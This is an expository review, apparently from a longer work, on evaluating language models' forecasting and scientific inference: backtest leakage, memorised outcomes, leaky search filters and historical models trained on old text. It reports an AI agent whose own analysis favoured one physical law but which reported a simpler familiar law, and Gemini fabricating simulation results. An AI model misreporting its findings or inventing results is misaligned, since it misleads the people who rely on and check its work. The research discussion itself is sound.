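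Recent models can do the calculation well if someone supplies the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify fictional proteins from experimental results. They told the models how likely each protein was beforehand and how likely each result was for each protein. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the correct protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program using Bayes' rule did. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program. In a harder version that required simulations, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation results until the researchers let it run code, and then it matched the program too. But in real research nobody supplies these probabilities, and an agent has to judge for itself how likely a labelling mistake is.

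An agent can also do the right calculation and then report something else. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude-based agent measurements from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. When gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2, the agent recovered the new law in four of five trials. When air resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6, the agent succeeded in only one of five. In one of the failures, its analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which resistance is proportional to speed, because that was simpler.

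Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and two of those used unaltered laws, so the study can't yet show that familiarity caused the failures. But the familiar law in that trial was accurate enough to pass both of the study's tests on new data. Anyone who checked only its predictions would have accepted it without learning that the agent's analysis had supported a different law.

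## Can questions about later events separate recall from inference?

Asking a model about events that happened after its training keeps it from remembering the answers, and takes less work than editing data files by hand. For example, a model whose training text ends in June can't have memorized the result of a November election. Evaluators call a set of such questions a temporal holdout. A model that does well on one isn't recalling outcomes, although it may still be repeating what most people expected to happen.

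The same method could test a model's predictions about research, for example by asking what a clinical trial will find before the results come out. Most studies ask about politics, business and the economy, where many questions get clear answers each month. They usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a model gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

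### Waiting for the answer

In the safest version of the test, nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, keeps adding questions about future events and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. The research group Epoch AI notes that this rules out contamination from training data.

By this measure the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares the systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute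 has planned a new round of human forecasts.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs live contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that isn't statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points.

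### Why evaluators backtest

A live test can take months, by which time the company may have replaced the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers therefore usually run a backtest. They choose a past date, ask what the model would have predicted then, and score the answer at once. But the outcome is already public and can reach the model by several routes, a problem called leakage or look-ahead bias.

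The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 could use the question, since she died in 2022. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 was "no". A model given the test date can deduce this without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed similar deductions. Evaluators can prevent this by using only questions for which any possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

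Questions that researchers write from news reports are often worse. One asked whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

A careful evaluator can remove such questions, but will find it much harder to remove outcomes that the model memorized because they happened before its training cutoff.

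### Telling a model to forget

Some evaluators have told the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models by telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They used 477 questions from Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the rest had resolved after the latest. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets.

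People found the older and newer questions about equally hard. Early predictions by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The instruction closed 48% of the models' gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily.

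Sometimes a model's answer clearly relies on later events. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash said it was certain because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had approved it. Those approvals came after the cutoff date the model was supposed to observe. Such clear cases were rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that history suggested a 10% to 20% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, then answered 4%. Its reasoning mentions nothing from after 2022, and a reader can't tell whether the lower number came from judgement or memory.

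More than 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. The three models trained specifically for reasoning mentioned later events least often in their reasoning and had the largest gap (0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other six).

### Skill, recency and leakage

To check whether memory caused the gap, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran later, scored 0.136 (lower is better). The two were about level on questions whose outcomes neither could have seen, which suggests that GPT-5.1 isn't a worse forecaster in general. However, DeepSeek's training text also covered more of the weeks leading up to the 2024 events, which could have improved its forecasts even if the text didn't include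 the outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this advantage recency. In their account, a backtest score combines a model's forecasting skill, its legitimate extra knowledge of the period near its cutoff (recency), and any outcomes it memorized (leakage). Better scores on questions from before the cutoff than on those from after it are the usual warning sign of leakage, but recency can also cause this difference.

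They showed this by running the check on questions whose outcomes the models shouldn't have been able to memorize. For each of five leading models, they used only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff. They measured how much the model improved on a human crowd:

improvement = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

The researchers then compared the earlier half of each model's questions with the later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, and so failed the check. When they compared all five models over the same period, the gaps shrank together, which is consistent with the models' knowledge going out of date.

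### Why more questions don't solve the problem

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of backtest scores can reveal how much a model gained from leakage. Before the cutoff, an evaluator sees only the final loss:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The honest loss is what the model would have scored using only legitimate knowledge. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Its honest loss on the older questions might have been 0.15, with no leakage and a real advantage from more recent knowledge, or 0.20, with leakage of 0.05. Both explanations fit the same scores, so collecting more scores wouldn't show which is correct.

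Equal scores before and after the training cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. If the older questions are harder, a model without leakage might have a loss of 0.25 on them and 0.20 on the newer ones. Leakage that lowered the loss on the older questions by 0.05 would then make the two scores equal.

The observed Brier loss in the first example is 0.15. Since a Brier loss can't exceed 1, leakage could in theory have reduced it by anything from 0 to 0.85. Most of that range is implausible, because a model can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. But even if we assume the loss without leakage was at most 0.25, the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, which is a large range compared with an observed loss of 0.15.

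### What a partial memory is worth

A model can forecast an event better even if it only partly remembers the outcome. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the value it would have had without the leak to the true outcome. If w = 0, the model remembers nothing useful, and if w = 1, it gives the outcome with certainty.

Suppose the honest forecast for an event is 0.6 and the event happens. The honest loss, b0, is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the model uses half of the leaked signal, its forecast moves halfway to 1, to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.04. Half of the signal therefore gives 75% of the full gain, a reduction of 0.12 out of a possible 0.16.

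In general, the remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the remaining loss is (1 − w)² times b0. The saving is therefore:

leakage = b0 × (1 − (1 − w)²) = b0·w(2 − w)

With w = 0.3, a model already gets 51% of the full gain. The gain also depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been, as the table shows for an event that happens.

| Honest forecast | Honest loss | Forecast with half the signal | Loss with half the signal | Saving |
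|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Leakage therefore distorts results most when outcomes are surprising, which is when an evaluator most wants to know whether a model can reason to a conclusion that differs from the consensus.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy's omitted them. With one document per question, the first copy's loss was about 0.01 lower than the second's, and with 64, the highest number tested, it was 0.063 lower. With 64 documents, the gain grew from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted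 most of this pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read. The formula also assumes that leaked text never misleads, but false or confused reports surely sometimes do.

### Two ways to measure the leak

To estimate the honest loss, an evaluator needs outside information, such as the model's training cutoff. The effect of recency should fade gradually, but leakage should stop at the cutoff because a model can't memorize outcomes from after it. If the loss is 0.18 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.22 on those that resolved just after, the estimated leakage at that date is the difference, 0.04. This estimate holds only if honest performance changes smoothly across the cutoff and the evaluator has the right date. It is also a poor guide to leakage on questions that resolved years earlier.

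The other source is a comparison model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's loss rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.22 after, while the comparison model's rises from 0.18 to 0.23 on the same questions. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two increases, 0.07 and 0.05, which is 0.02. Adding this to the backtest loss of 0.15 gives a corrected score of 0.17. The method assumes that, without leakage, both losses would have risen by the same amount, though the models don't have to be equally good. A weak comparison model that can't use recent knowledge will make leakage look larger than it is.

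The planted leaks showed that even a real jump can be larger than the improvement a leak causes. At the chosen cutoff, the jump was 0.052 in the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. The leak improved forecasts by only 0.024 on average, less than half of the first copy's jump. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", that copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which widened the jump by making its forecasts of later events worse.

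Zhang and Stadie then applied the comparison method to five models whose scores were better before the tested date than after it. With GPT-5 as the comparison model, they found no significant leakage at that date in any of the five. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for their main target, a Qwen model, rose to 0.055, as expected from a weak comparison.

The five may still have had some leakage, because the tests could reliably detect it only above a threshold that ranged from 0.046 to 0.098 across models. For the Qwen model, the boundary probably fell inside the training period, so any leakage that was equal on both sides of it would have cancelled out.

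There was one probable leak, in GPT-5.5. Its loss jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that related models had made in real time. But that estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant jump of 0.034. The method can detect a large leak in a real model. On dated programming problems, it found jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no significant jumps at the other dates.

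### Asking with no evidence at all

An evaluator can look for memorized outcomes more directly by giving the model a date and no information about what happened. In July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "don't know" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

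Their recall score for each company and date is P(up) + P(down), the probability that the model answers "up" or "down". The score was at least 0.95 for 23% of the company-days in the model's training period. Among 7,806 company-days in 2024, just after the cutoff, it never reached 0.0001. Part of that drop could come from the model having learned to say "unknown" about recent dates, but the Kodak answer is hard to explain without memory.

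A model may remember a price change without using that memory when it makes a forecast from the news. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether the model's readings of headlines predicted share prices better on dates with high recall scores, and found that they did. When the recall score was one standard deviation higher, the link between the readings and share prices was stronger by about a third of its usual size.

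This suggests that memory contributed to the forecasts, though the test can't measure how much. Dates with high recall scores also tend to have heavy press coverage, and headlines may be more informative on those dates anyway. The effect disappeared after the cutoff, but that is a weak check because nearly all recall scores were then zero, leaving little variation between dates to compare.

A model can beat chance on these questions without remembering the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2%. Some of the models were trained only on text from before a fixed date, so they couldn't have known most of the outcomes. They still scored an AUROC of up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, because they associated some periods with stronger growth. Six of seven modern models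 beat one of these date-limited models on the same questions, which is better evidence of recall than beating chance.

Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't determine whether this memory also improved the models' economic forecasts. Any advantage was a few percent of the forecast error, but they had so few quarters of data that the smallest difference their test could reliably detect was between 8.8% and 13.1%.

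### Altering the market

Changing the evidence can also show whether a forecast depends on it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o by removing or changing company news, replacing share prices with averages or random movements, and altering financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The paper takes this as proof that the agents were reciting memorized patterns.

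That is too strong, because the measure counts every unchanged prediction, even when the altered data gave no good reason to change it. An agent choosing between a few options will also often give the same answer for different reasons. The researchers who edited the gene files avoided this problem by working out beforehand which answer each file supported. Still, an agent that keeps four out of five predictions after its news and prices have changed probably makes little use of them.

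*Profit Mirage* also reports that the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in late 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff, than in mid-2021, although the market rose by about 13% in both periods. Zhang and Stadie's argument applies to this before-and-after check too. Memorized prices could explain the drop, but so could out-of-date knowledge or a strategy that suited 2021.

### Blurred cutoffs

All of these tests depend on knowing when a model's training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues describe companies' stated cutoffs as a guideline rather than a guarantee. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, a month after its official cutoff. When a prompt stated that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October, but later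 training can also include text from after the main training period.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured when models' financial knowledge ends. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 and looked for the month when a model's accuracy dropped and stayed lower. The last column gives the middle 90% of the estimates they got by repeating the analysis on resampled questions.

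| Model | Company's stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

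Some models' knowledge declines gradually as events get more recent. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall on questions about October 2025 and didn't level off until June 2026. In such a model, leakage also fades over several months, so there may be no sharp jump to find. "Cutoff" can also mean different things. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge but says its training data ran until July.

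This weakens Zhang and Stadie's claim that their five models couldn't have seen any of the outcomes. They left a 30-day margin after each documented cutoff, which wouldn't have been enough for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. The check over a shared period supports their explanation, but a later start would have been safer. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date, because companies don't normally change a model's weights after releasing it.

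The benchmark also shows that recall can drop without hurting forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled 87% of companies' quarterly earnings from before its knowledge started to fade, but 31% from after that point. When it forecast those earnings from older financial reports, its errors were larger for the later period, but the increase was no greater than an older model's on the same questions. A model may know an outcome without using it in a forecast, so a high recall score is a reason to investigate a backtest but isn't enough to correct the backtest's score.

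### Search can bring the answer back

A model that can't have memorized the outcome may still find it online. Evaluators often let models search the web but set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on about 390 questions. For 71% of them, Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and for 41% it returned a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

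Many of these pages were old but had changed since they were published. One was a 2016 article about North Korea's missiles, and the list of related stories at the bottom mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which strongly suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-120b some of these pages for 93 questions that it couldn't have seen in training. It scored 0.242 with pages that contained no later information and 0.108 with pages that leaked a lot of it. The researchers chose questions for which Google returned the answer, so leaks would distort the average backtest less.

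Even a page that hasn't changed can leak information about later events by appearing in search results, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results, though it was little known abroad until the pandemic.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built a search tool to reduce leaks of later information for 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. It combined about 20 million news pages saved before that date with live web pages, which another model checked without seeing the question. The checker withheld 16% of the live pages. Agents limited to the saved pages achieved about four fifths of the improvement that search provided, so most of the benefit didn't come from leaks.

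### Repeating what everyone expected

Even with every leak closed, a model can do well by repeating the consensus forecast. Prediction markets such as Polymarket make this easy, because traders' bets set a price that works as a shared probability. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price for some of its questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a program that just returned the price, with no other information about the events, would have outscored 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested. None clearly beat the price once he allowed for the few that would do so by luck.

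Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites so their agents couldn't copy the price. On 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six of the eight agents did about as well as the market. But the agents could still read experts' forecasts. When every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, the agents found those forecasts and made the same mistake, treating the few dissenters as unlikely to be right. Without search, models tended to assume the current trend would continue.

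A model can score well in most months by predicting that trends will continue, because they usually do. This approach fails when something new contradicts the accepted view, such as when a patient's leukaemia cells lose CD19.

A fairer test is whether a model's departures from the consensus improve its score across all questions, because any model that habitually disagreed would score well on the questions the consensus got wrong. This test needs many questions. Suppose the market gives each of a series of unrelated events a 70% chance, a model gives each 80%, and 80% is correct. The model's average squared error will be 0.16, against the market's 0.17. A difference that small would take about 250 resolved questions to reach two standard errors, and Wang and colleagues had 54.

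## What can models trained only on old text show?

Evaluators can test a new model only on the few months of events since its training cutoff. They can test over a much longer period if they train a model from scratch on text written before an earlier date. This historical model can't recall later discoveries, whereas a modern model still can, even when evaluators tell it to forget them.

Suppose a model trained on nothing written since 1900 produces the claim that light comes in separate packets of energy, as Einstein proposed in 1905. It either inferred the idea from evidence available by 1900 or repeated an earlier author's suggestion. The second explanation is hard to exclude because most discoveries have forerunners. Hendrik Lorentz published much of the mathematics of special relativity in 1904, a year before Einstein's paper, so a model with a 1904 cutoff could appear to derive equations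 that were in its training text.

### Yearly models for financial forecasts

Some historical models have recent cutoffs because their makers want to backtest financial forecasts without leakage. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of web text crawled no later than its cutoff year.

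The models then classified 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and the researchers compared these classifications with the next day's returns. In the clean version of the test, the previous year's model classified each year's headlines. In the leaky version, the 2024 model classified all of them, including those from years whose share prices its training text might have covered.

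When the model trained only on old text gave a reading one standard deviation more favourable, the next day's return was 0.283 percentage points higher. The increase was 0.330 points with the 2024 model, so removing the later text weakened the link by about 14%. The Sharpe ratio, a trading strategy's average return divided by how much the return varies, fell by 12%, from 3.65 to 3.20.

The paper also reports a much larger "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points. It comes from this equation, with β₂ scaled to one standard deviation of the difference in brackets:

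next-day return = β₁ × clean reading + β₂ × (2024 model's reading − clean reading) + company and date effects

A positive β₂ means that adding the 2024 model's reading to the clean one improves the prediction. But this can happen without any leakage, because combining readings from two equally good models usually improves the prediction if they make different mistakes. The 14% is easier to interpret, though it may partly reflect recency and a small difference in ability. The 2024 model averaged 41.8 on general language tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model.

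He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar series with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Their models achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 on newswire stories, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary model. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent forecasting skill remains without leakage. The other 46% reflects both leakage and differences in ability, because the ordinary models were mostly larger and were trained on far more text. Yan and colleagues compared models of the same size and design and found a loss of only 12%, so most of the gap in He and colleagues' results may come from differences in ability.

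To check whether text from after each model's cutoff had leaked into its training data, He and colleagues had each model continue a list of US presidents. No model named a president elected after its cutoff. But the models also missed 16 of the 83 answers that their training text should have covered, and the 2016 version listed Martin Luther King after Barack Obama. With that many errors, a model could have been trained on text about a later election and still failed to name the winner.

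### Three models from before 1931

Other researchers have moved the cutoff back a century. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a smaller model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at modern physics.

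张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift whose passenger can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed to connect the observations and produced plausible sentences in the style of its old books.

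Even the good answer may have repeated the training text. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses, so the model could have taken the idea from his work and applied it to light. Someone who knows modern physics will also notice one promising phrase among many failures, though a reader in 1900 might have seen nothing special in it.

Levine and colleagues mention relativity as a possible test of historical models, but they tested programming, which is easier to grade. They showed their models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The historical models improved slowly with size, but they solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model was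 given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It could also be luck, since a model with 100 attempts can try many small edits.

Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, suggests testing for an easier discovery than relativity. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits correspond to Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false statements. Sloan asked Talkie whether such a correspondence might exist, and it replied, "I think not." Sloan admits that asking once isn't a fair test. The question also gave away the hardest part of Shannon's insight, thinking to compare the two subjects.

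### Measuring what leaked

A historical model is useful only if later text really stayed out. Luo and colleagues checked this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. They first measured how much each event's description surprised a model:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

If a model gives a 50-byte description of an event a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰, the surprise is 80 bits ÷ 50 bytes, or 1.6 bits per byte. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 on events from before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. This rise suggests that most later text stayed out of the training data, but a few leaks would barely change the average. If 1% of the later events had leaked and had the same average surprise as the earlier ones, the average for later events would have been only about 0.004 lower.

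The researchers therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. Under the loose rule, the detail alone was enough. The table gives results for the versions tuned to answer questions. For TypewriterLM, it shows the version with the most tuning data.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / loose) | Later events recalled (strict / loose) |
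|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The models failed to recall most of what was legitimately in their training text, so their low leak rates don't show that few later events leaked in. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events under the loose rule. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its 0.6% leak rate implies that about 3% of the later events were in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one stray volume and be harder to recall than an older event that appears in hundreds of books. It could also be lower if some of the correct details were guesses.

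Talkie had no strict leaks, yet its makers report that it can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In an earlier run of the recall test, it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933. Hla's models also passed the strict test, but according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a page published with one of them, the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900. A good score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data contains nothing from after its cutoff date.

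### How modern knowledge gets back in

Luo and colleagues traced some of their leaks to library catalogues. For a journal or other series, the catalogue may give only the year of the first volume, so the date filter let in every later volume. The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 leaked into TypewriterLM's training, probably through a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an earlier version, likely through the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

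An old book can also contain new text. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. Levine and colleagues found that recent AI transcription software can insert modern facts when transcribing an old page, so they used conventional software, although it makes more spelling errors.

Teaching a historical model to answer questions also risks introducing modern influence, because developers usually rely on a modern AI model to write or grade the examples. Talkie's makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

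Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by accepting a sample answer only if every word in it came from one old passage or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Yan and colleagues used a similar rule. These rules keep out new names and dates, but modern models still helped choose the passages and write the questions, so some modern judgement about what is worth asking remains.

People can also supply modern knowledge in the prompt. Hla's lift example rests on an insight Einstein had in 1907, years after the model's cutoff. The most useful fact about the photoelectric effect also came after the cutoff. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light ejects more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which the wave theory couldn't easily explain.

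Extra training can move a model's cutoff date. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the page for the chat model on which Hla's physics reasoning models are based, lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. The model's training text may therefore include discussion of energy quanta, which Max Planck introduced in December 1900.

### Could a model rediscover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on everything known by 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This task differs from Hla's. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea behind the lift thought experiment, and had predicted that gravity bends light. The model would still have to work out that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe how.

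The Einstein Test, a more detailed version of the proposal, allows other discoveries. A committee of experts secretly chooses a breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that came before it. The model can request experiments, and the committee supplies any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. The model passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

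The committee would have to describe the unsolved problem without hinting at the answer, which is difficult for people who already know it. For example, Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, but astronomers in 1911 had many small discrepancies to worry about. Picking out this one would already give the model a hint about where to look.

Mercury also shows why a wrong answer can be reasonable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also explained Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. A model that proposed Vulcan would fail the test even though the same reasoning had worked for Uranus. A model that explained every discrepancy with a new theory of gravity would have the right idea about Mercury but be wrong about Uranus. One success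 with relativity wouldn't reveal this habit, so a fair test would have to include problems that don't need a new theory.

A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the models are small and old text is scarce. Even the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model in He and colleagues' study was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as Talkie. Talkie's training text also contains many transcription errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

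Talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English text, but Einstein published in German, and the geometry he needed was available mainly in German and French. Adding more English text therefore wouldn't fill the most important gap in their training data for relativity.

Results also depend on how the evaluator asks the question. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. When they compared the probabilities that Talkie gave to right and wrong answers, its base version got 44% of the knowledge and inference questions right and its chat version 25%. But in Luo and colleagues' recall test, which required written answers, the chat version scored 34.5% under the strict rule and the base version 2.9%. A model that fails to write down a theory may therefore have learned more about it than its answer shows.

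In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) expects failure because, he argues, language models can generalize from many examples and deduce consequences from stated assumptions, but can't invent the assumptions from only a few observations. His main example is general relativity. Hla's result fits this view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model was too small. Only a much stronger historical model could help decide between them.

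Evaluators can avoid leaks from old books by testing a model on simulated observations. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model several imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. This is clearer evidence of a failure to generalize, though the model was specialized for orbits and had not read any physics.

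### From old models to current ones

If a model trained only on text from before relativity derived the theory, that would prove that a model of its size and design can reach such a conclusion without having it in its training data. A larger model of the same kind probably could too. But a current model has also been trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, so the result wouldn't show how the current model produced any particular answer.

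Comparing a model trained on old text with one trained on modern text can't settle this either. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, and the twin did better on average. About half of its lead on knowledge tests disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They attribute some of the rest to transcription errors and differences in subject matter. The yearly finance models come closer to a fair comparison, but they are too small to show much about how today's largest models reason.

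An evaluator would learn more by also changing the evidence, as the researchers did with the gene files. The evaluator could tell a historical model that brighter light gives each ejected electron more energy, as the wave theory predicts. If the model still proposed light quanta, its answer wouldn't depend on the observation supposed to have led to it, even if no later text had leaked into its training data.

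## What does finance teach about results picked from many trials?

A model trained only on old text can't recall later events, but a good score on past data can still be due to chance. Suppose a researcher at an investment fund tries 1,000 trading rules on the same ten years of share prices and reports the one that earned the most. None of the rules uses a price from after the day of the trade, so there is no leakage. The best rule will probably look good anyway, because a few of the 1,000 will happen to fit random price movements in those ten years. Researchers call this backtest overfitting.

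*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) compares reporting a result picked from many trials to a well-known fraud. A swindler emails a stock-market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that prices will rise next month and the other half that prices will fall. He drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats this each month with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. To judge his record, they would need to know about the other 10,230 people, who each received a wrong forecast.

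### How good does the best of many useless strategies look?

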